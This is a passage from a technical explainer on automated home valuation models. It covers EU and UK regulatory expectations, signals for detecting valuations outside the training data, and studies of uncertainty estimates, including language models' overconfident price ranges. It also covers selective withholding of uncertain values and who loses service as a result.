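The European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common standards for EU bank supervision, gives more detailed guidance on the models themselves. Its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) say that banks' advanced statistical models should be specific to the property and location at a fine enough level, such as the postcode. Banks should regularly test the models against actual sale prices and base them on recent, high-quality data and a sample of sales that is large and representative enough. A bank remains responsible for a model's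 performance even if it buys the model from a vendor.

These criteria address thin markets more directly than the five US factors do. A model that uses a whole region's sales to value a village home might fail the location requirement, and one with only four local sales might fail the sample requirement. However, the EBA doesn't specify how large a sample is sufficient or set a minimum accuracy. For new home loans, it expects a qualified valuer to take responsibility for the valuation and use a model only as support, so a person should review the hard cases.

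UK lenders rely on models alone more often but restrict where they use them. PwC (2026) surveyed 11 of the 20 largest UK mortgage lenders in February and March. The table shows the share of cases in which these lenders relied on an AVM.

| Type of property | New lending | Remortgaging |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-occupied | 23% | 43% |
| Buy-to-let | 3% | 9% |

The owner-occupied share of new lending was 11% in 2022. Lenders use automated valuation models (AVMs) more for remortgages because those loans tend to be smaller relative to the home's value and never involve newly built homes. They rarely rely on an AVM for landlords' loans because they also need to know the likely rent and whether the home is in a suitable condition to let.

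The lenders first exclude some homes based on location, value, construction type or form of ownership. For the rest, they set a maximum loan-to-value ratio that depends on the model's confidence score or FSD and on the probability of negative equity (owing more than the home is worth). PwC does not give the cutoffs, but the calculation is simple. A borrower starts in negative equity if the model's percentage error exceeds 1/L − 1, where L is the loan divided by the model's value. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a lender that accepts a 1% chance of negative equity could lend the following amounts.

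| FSD | Largest loan, as a share of the model's value |
|---|---|
| 7% | 86% |
| 12% | 78% |
| 17% | 72% |

Lending less where the model is less certain is a sensible response to thin markets, because the lender does not have to prove that the model is accurate there. However, the FSD must be right. If the model gives an FSD of 7% for a home where its typical error is 17%, an 86% loan has a 17% chance of starting in negative equity, rather than the 1% implied by the stated FSD. Checking the FSD requires local sales, which are scarce in a thin market. Excluding the location avoids that problem, but borrowers there must then wait and pay for a valuer.

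New capital rules may extend UK lenders' use of AVMs to existing loans. The UK version of Basel 3.1, the international bank capital standards, includes a five-year limit on the age of a valuation and a requirement linked to a 10% fall in property values. Most of the surveyed lenders now update old values with a house price index, which is cheap and simple, but some plan to switch to AVMs by 2030. PwC found that the rules had mainly prompted wider discussion of AVMs and were seldom the only reason for a change.

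A house price index assumes that every home in an area has changed in value by the same percentage, so an AVM could be more accurate where it has good data on individual homes, but it may be no better than the index where it has little. Revaluing the home behind a loan does not produce a sale price against which to check the two estimates.

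## Detecting valuations that lie outside the data

A lender has to accept or reject a valuation before the home sells, when there is no sale price to check it against. The lender can examine only the home's recorded features, the sales used to train the model and the model's behavior. Modelers have derived five main warning signals from these, and each detects some causes of error but misses others.

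### Five warning signals

The simplest signal is the distance from a home to the most similar home in the training data. This distance combines every recorded feature, so the modeler first puts features such as floor area, age and location on a common scale. In the city described earlier, no home above 300 m² had sold. If floor areas there have a standard deviation of 50 m², a home of 500 m² is at least four standard deviations from any sold home.

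In *Predicting into unknown space* (2020), Meyer and Pebesma, who work on environmental maps, proposed a rule for deciding when a case is too different from a model's training data. A model's area of applicability contains the cases for which its error should be similar to its error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. According to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), a case lies outside this area if it differs more from the training data than the cases in cross-validation did. Meyer and Pebesma advise treating predictions outside the area with extreme care or leaving them out.

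Local density is the number of training homes within that distance. A farmhouse with one very similar training home and no other neighbors passes the distance test but has low density.

A third signal is disagreement among models. The modeler can train many models of the same type, each on a different random resample of the sales (a bootstrapped ensemble), and measure how much their valuations of a property differ.

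The fourth signal is predicted error, which comes from a second model trained on the first one's past errors. Zillow's patent application *Confident Processing of Valuations from Distributed Models Systems and Methods* (He, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, in which a confidence model is trained on predicted and actual values and sorts homes into bins. The fifth is the width of a quantile range, the gap between a low and a high estimate of the price.

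### What each signal can detect

| Signal | Too few sales | Noisy prices and unseen condition | Pull toward the average | Sold homes unlike unsold ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Yes, for unusual recorded features | No | No | Only if the records differ |
| Local density | Yes | No | No | Only if the records differ |
| Disagreement | Often, but similar models can share an error | Very little | No | No |
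| Predicted error | Only if similar homes have sold | Yes, on average for a type of home | Size but not direction | No |
| Quantile width | Only if similar homes have sold | Yes, on average for a type of home | Size but not direction | No |

Disagreement among tree models is a poor signal that a home lies outside the data. Suppose the top leaf in the earlier example holds 25 homes whose prices have a standard deviation of 10%. Trees trained on different resamples would value the 500 m² home within about 2% of one another (10%/√25), but all of them would be roughly 35% too low. Comparing different types of model works better, since a linear regression would value the same home at $2.0 million, well above the trees' valuations.

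No distance measure can detect a leaking roof that the records omit. The two 1975 houses have identical records, so the distance between them is zero, although their prices differed by $80,000. A predicted-error model is more useful here. Because the valuation model missed each price by $40,000, the predicted-error model would predict an error of $40,000 for the next house with the same records, but this prediction would not show whether that house had a bad roof.

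Predicted error is too low if the houses that sell are easier to value than the rest. In the county where run-down houses rarely sell, the model valued every house at $211,200. Its average error was about $15,000 on the houses that sold, but would be about $21,500 on all houses. A second model trained on those sales to predict the error would predict about $15,000 for every house.

### The Oslo apartment tests

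Pollestad, Næss and Oust (2024), in *Towards a Better Uncertainty Quantification in Automated Valuation Models*, compared predicted error, a bootstrapped ensemble and quantile width on 51,747 Oslo apartment sales. They valued the apartments with XGBoost, a type of boosted trees. They call their approach Automated Valuation Model Uncertainty (AVMU), and AI Singapore's *Avoiding Costly Mistakes with Uncertainty Quantification for Algorithmic Home Valuations* (2025) gives the steps for the predicted-error version, also known as direct loss estimation:

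1. Split the sales into, say, five parts, and value each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. Calculate each home's absolute error, |ŷ − y|, where ŷ is the model's value and y the sale price.
3. Train a second model, F, to predict that error from ŷ and the home's features, x.
4. For a new home i, report AVMUᵢ = F(ŷᵢ, xᵢ).

The first step matters because a model fits its own training homes too closely, which would make the errors look too small.

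The second model mainly has to put homes in the right order, so the article suggests training it to maximize Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of homes and D is the difference between a home's rank by predicted error and its rank by actual error. Suppose the second model predicts errors of 6%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 12% for the invented homes A to E, whose actual errors were 5%, 2%, 3%, 8% and 30%. Only A and C are in the wrong order, so ΣD² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The predicted error for home E was still far too low, so a good ranking does not guarantee a reliable price range.

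The formula also measures errors as amounts of money, which tends to make expensive homes look the most uncertain. A $50,000 error on a $1 million home is 5%, while a $40,000 error on a $150,000 home is 27% and a much bigger problem for a lender. Training the second model on percentage errors would avoid this.

In Oslo, all three signals had a moderate positive correlation with the absolute error. That may be close to the best possible result. Suppose half of all homes have a typical error of 5% and the other half 10%, and a signal identifies the two groups perfectly. If errors follow a bell curve, the signal's correlation with the absolute error is only about 0.39, because many homes in the uncertain group sell close to the model's value.

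The three signals were also highly correlated. Pollestad and colleagues combined them in another model, a technique called stacking, to improve performance. In the combined model, the bootstrapped ensemble was the better signal for most apartments, and quantile width was better for larger and more expensive ones. The weakness of tree ensembles at the top of the size range could explain this difference, but so could greater price noise among expensive apartments.

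*Harnessing uncertainty* (Pollestad and Oust, 2025) later used a simulation to test whether such a signal helps buyers. It compared buyers who chose Oslo apartments at random, buyers who relied on human evaluation of the model's values, and buyers who used the uncertainty estimates to avoid risky purchases. The last group had higher potential profit margins and bought a larger share of the apartments. The higher margins fit the earlier overpayment formula, under which the average overpayment falls from 13.6% to 5.6% when buyers bid on homes with a typical error of 7% instead of 17%.

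Oslo is a dense market, so these results say little about remote or unusual homes.

### Unusual homes can be easy to value

In *LOCUS*, Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared an outlier flag with predicted error for homes in King County, which includes Seattle. They trained a random forest to predict house prices and counted roughly the largest 30% of errors as large. They then used different scores to accept about 70% of homes. Their own method, LOCUS, predicts the distribution of the valuation error, corrects it using held-out sales, and reports a dollar limit that the error should exceed only 10% of the time.

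The middle column of the table gives their results. The last column follows from them if 30% of all test homes had large errors.

| Score used to choose homes | Large errors among accepted homes | Large errors among rejected homes |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier flag | 34.8% | about 19% |
| Predicted spread of prices | 26.6% | about 38% |
| Predicted error (LOCUS) | about 19% | about 56% |

The outlier flag did worse than choosing homes at random. It used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a home as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. It flagged two homes that sold for about $215,000 and $220,000, although the model's valuations were off by only $2,850 and $11,910. It did not flag a home that the model valued at $1.65 million but that sold for $2.2 million.

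Measuring errors in dollars partly explains this result, because an expensive home in an expensive area is not unusual but can easily have a six-figure error. The flag might have done better with percentage errors. It did catch a house valued at $338,000 that sold for $150,000, the largest percentage error among the six examples in the paper. But the flag did worse than the predicted spread on 10 of the paper's 13 datasets, so the problem is not limited to housing.

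The predicted spread of prices was also a weak guide, because it measures how much prices vary rather than how well the model fits them. For the $150,000 house, the predicted spread was only $17,150, but the actual error was $187,830, just below the LOCUS limit of $188,920.

Barreto and colleagues also tried a version that raises the predicted error for homes far from their 50th-nearest neighbor, but it made almost no difference in King County. The test homes came from the same market as the training homes, so only a few lay far outside the data, where accounting for local density might have helped.

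### Tests outside the range of the data

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) created test cases outside the range of the training data, using California housing data on 20,640 census block groups rather than individual homes. They picked the two most influential features and withheld from training every block group in the lowest or highest 2.5% on either one. By their formula, these extreme cases made up about half of the shifted test set.

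They compared a single neural network with three methods that measure disagreement among several predictions. A deep ensemble trains ten networks separately, BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off. The table compares the actual error with the stated error, which is the square root of the method's average predicted variance. Prices are scaled so that their full range is about 1.

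| Method | Actual error, ordinary test | Actual error, shifted test | Stated error, ordinary test | Stated error, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The single network's error rose more than fivefold, but its estimate of that error only doubled. The deep ensemble estimated its error at more than three times the actual value, so its estimates are useful for flagging valuations that lie outside the data but too wide to serve as price ranges. The single network still had the best calibration scores on the shifted test, which shows that average calibration scores are a poor guide to extreme cases.

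These results may not apply to AVMs that use trees. Outside the data, small differences in slope make neural networks' predictions diverge, while trees' predictions stay close together.

Networks can also be overconfident outside the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU classifiers almost always give high confidence far from the data. The network's score for each class changes linearly there, so the gap between the top class and the others keeps growing. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) prevents this by adding an extra class that dominates far from the data. A price model has no classes, but a similar problem can arise if a ReLU network outputs the logarithm of the predicted variance. That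 logarithm also becomes linear far from the data, so the predicted variance can shrink toward zero as a home becomes less like those in the training data.

Evidence from other regression data is mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) added heavy noise to six datasets on subjects such as concrete strength and wine quality. Ensembles responded only partly to the noise, and Monte Carlo dropout hardly responded. The competing method that the paper was promoting responded on all six datasets.

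### Benchmarks beyond housing

Most research on out-of-distribution data concerns images and text, and many of the detectors it has produced work only with neural networks. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that these detectors cannot be used with boosted trees, which are among the best models for tabular data.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced the best-known benchmark for tables, but its 15 tasks are all yes-or-no classifications, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine newer models on three of those tasks. These models are pretrained on many other tables, but all nine still did worse on shifted data, with performance gaps between 0.003 and 0.060. For regression,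 *TabFSBench* (2025) lists Wild-Tab, which compares ten methods for coping with shifts, and the Shifts benchmarks, which focus on uncertainty.

Like the King County test, recent work on detection finds that unfamiliar data are not always hard to predict. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) separate harmful shifts, which make predictions worse, from benign ones, which do not. Their method briefly retrains part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while staying accurate on cases with known answers. These two goals conflict less when the new batch has shifted harmfully than when it is familiar, so the model stays more accurate on the known cases, and that higher accuracy triggers the alarm.

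Across 14 datasets, the method matched or outperformed 15 alternatives on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on benign ones. But the tests covered only classification, and the proof that the method works applies only to extreme shifts. In the main comparison, the researchers chose a setting using data they knew had shifted, so their limit on false alarms does not apply to those results.

The method tests a whole batch, so an AVM provider might use something similar to check a month's valuation requests, but not a request for one farmhouse. It also could not detect a change in prices alone. If every home in a county loses 10% of its value while the records stay the same, no signal based only on the records can detect the loss.

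### Price ranges from language models

Homeowners can also ask a language model for a price and a range. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1,000 homes in each of four markets. Each model received the home's description and ten example homes with prices, half nearby and half with similar features, and was asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the price. The table shows how many prices fell within the models' ranges and within conformal ranges from boosted trees.

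| Model | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.6% | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Boosted trees, conformal | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

GPT-4o-mini gave the narrowest ranges and had the lowest coverage in every market, so a user who took a narrow range as a sign of reliability would have trusted the most overconfident model. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's ranges averaged about $98,000 wide, compared with $316,000 for the boosted trees.

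In Beijing, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 41%, with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points. Such uniform errors suggest that the model's estimates reflected the wrong general price level, rather than mistakes about particular homes. Prices there had changed quickly, and adding a market report lowered the larger Llama model's error from 40% to 33%.

These models date from 2024, but later tests on other subjects found the same overconfidence. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that 99% ranges contained the answer to estimation questions only 65% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.2's 95% ranges contained the true value 20% of the time, and more reasoning effort did not improve calibration. Conformal correction removed most of the overconfidence in both studies. Training can also help. In *Quantile Regression with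 Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025), models trained specifically to predict price quantiles produced well-calibrated ranges for used cars and consumer products.

### Withholding uncertain values

A lender can use any of these signals for selective prediction, accepting a model's value only when its expected error is low enough. Suppose the lender requests values for 1,000 homes: 600 suburban homes with a typical error of 5%, 250 older homes with 10%, 100 rural homes with 17%, and 50 highly unusual homes with 30%. If errors follow a bell curve and the signal ranks the four groups correctly, the lender has these choices.

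| Homes valued | Hit rate | Mean absolute error | Within 10% | Values off by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban only | 60% | 4.0% | 95% | 0 |
| Plus older | 85% | 5.2% | 87% | 11 |
| Plus rural | 95% | 6.0% | 83% | 35 |
| All | 100% | 6.9% | 80% | 61 |

Withholding the 150 rural and unusual homes avoids 50 of the 61 largest errors, but it also discards about 57 valuations that would have been within 10% of the price. If the lender withheld 150 homes at random, the mean error would stay at 6.9%, so the benefit depends entirely on the ranking. In the California test, the ensembles ranked cases well, and their error fell steadily as the researchers removed the less certain ones.

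Predicted error and distance have different blind spots, so a lender could require a home to pass both tests.

Many lenders use a cascade, in which a home that the first model cannot value confidently goes to a second model, and perhaps a third. AVMetrics, responding to a request for information from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, recommended ranking several AVMs by tested performance and uncertainty for each area, property type and price tier, instead of relying on one. If a second model valued 100 of the 150 withheld homes, half of them to within 10%, the hit rate would rise from 85% to 95% and P10 would fall from 87% to about 84%.

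A cascade also gives a bad valuation more chances to pass. Suppose no model can value a certain home well, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly producing a high confidence score. If three such models are independent, the chance that at least one produces a high score is about 27%. Real models share sales and records, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the chance lower than 27%, but it also means a second model adds less new evidence.

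When no model can value a home confidently, a person usually assesses it. ATTOM describes approving high-confidence values automatically and sending the others for review. A valuer who then uses the model's figure needs to know how the model produced it. *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models* (2023) explains that European valuation standards allow valuers to use such a figure only if they are satisfied that the AVM report and its inputs and outputs are relevant.

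### Who loses service

Withholding uncertain values affects some owners much more than others. Bastos and Paquette found that larger and older homes were harder to value, as were homes in both low-income and high-income neighborhoods. When a value is withheld, wealthy owners can more easily pay for an appraisal. In Atlanta and Memphis, a single cutoff on predicted error would probably withhold many more values in majority-Black neighborhoods, where errors were larger, even if the model did not use race.

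When a mortgage lender's model cannot value a home, using an appraiser instead can protect the owner, because the appraiser may notice a new kitchen that the records omit. But the owner has to wait for the appraisal and often pay for it. The lender could reduce this burden by covering the fee.

Withholding uncertain valuations is harder to justify on a public website. Zillow's estimates helped sellers more in poorer neighborhoods despite being less accurate there, so removing the least certain ones would take information from people who have few other sources. A wide but well-calibrated range would warn them of the uncertainty and still give them some information.

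Providers could also store the withheld values and compare them with later sale prices. If many proved accurate, the cutoff would be too strict for those homes, and the provider could resume giving valuations to their owners.
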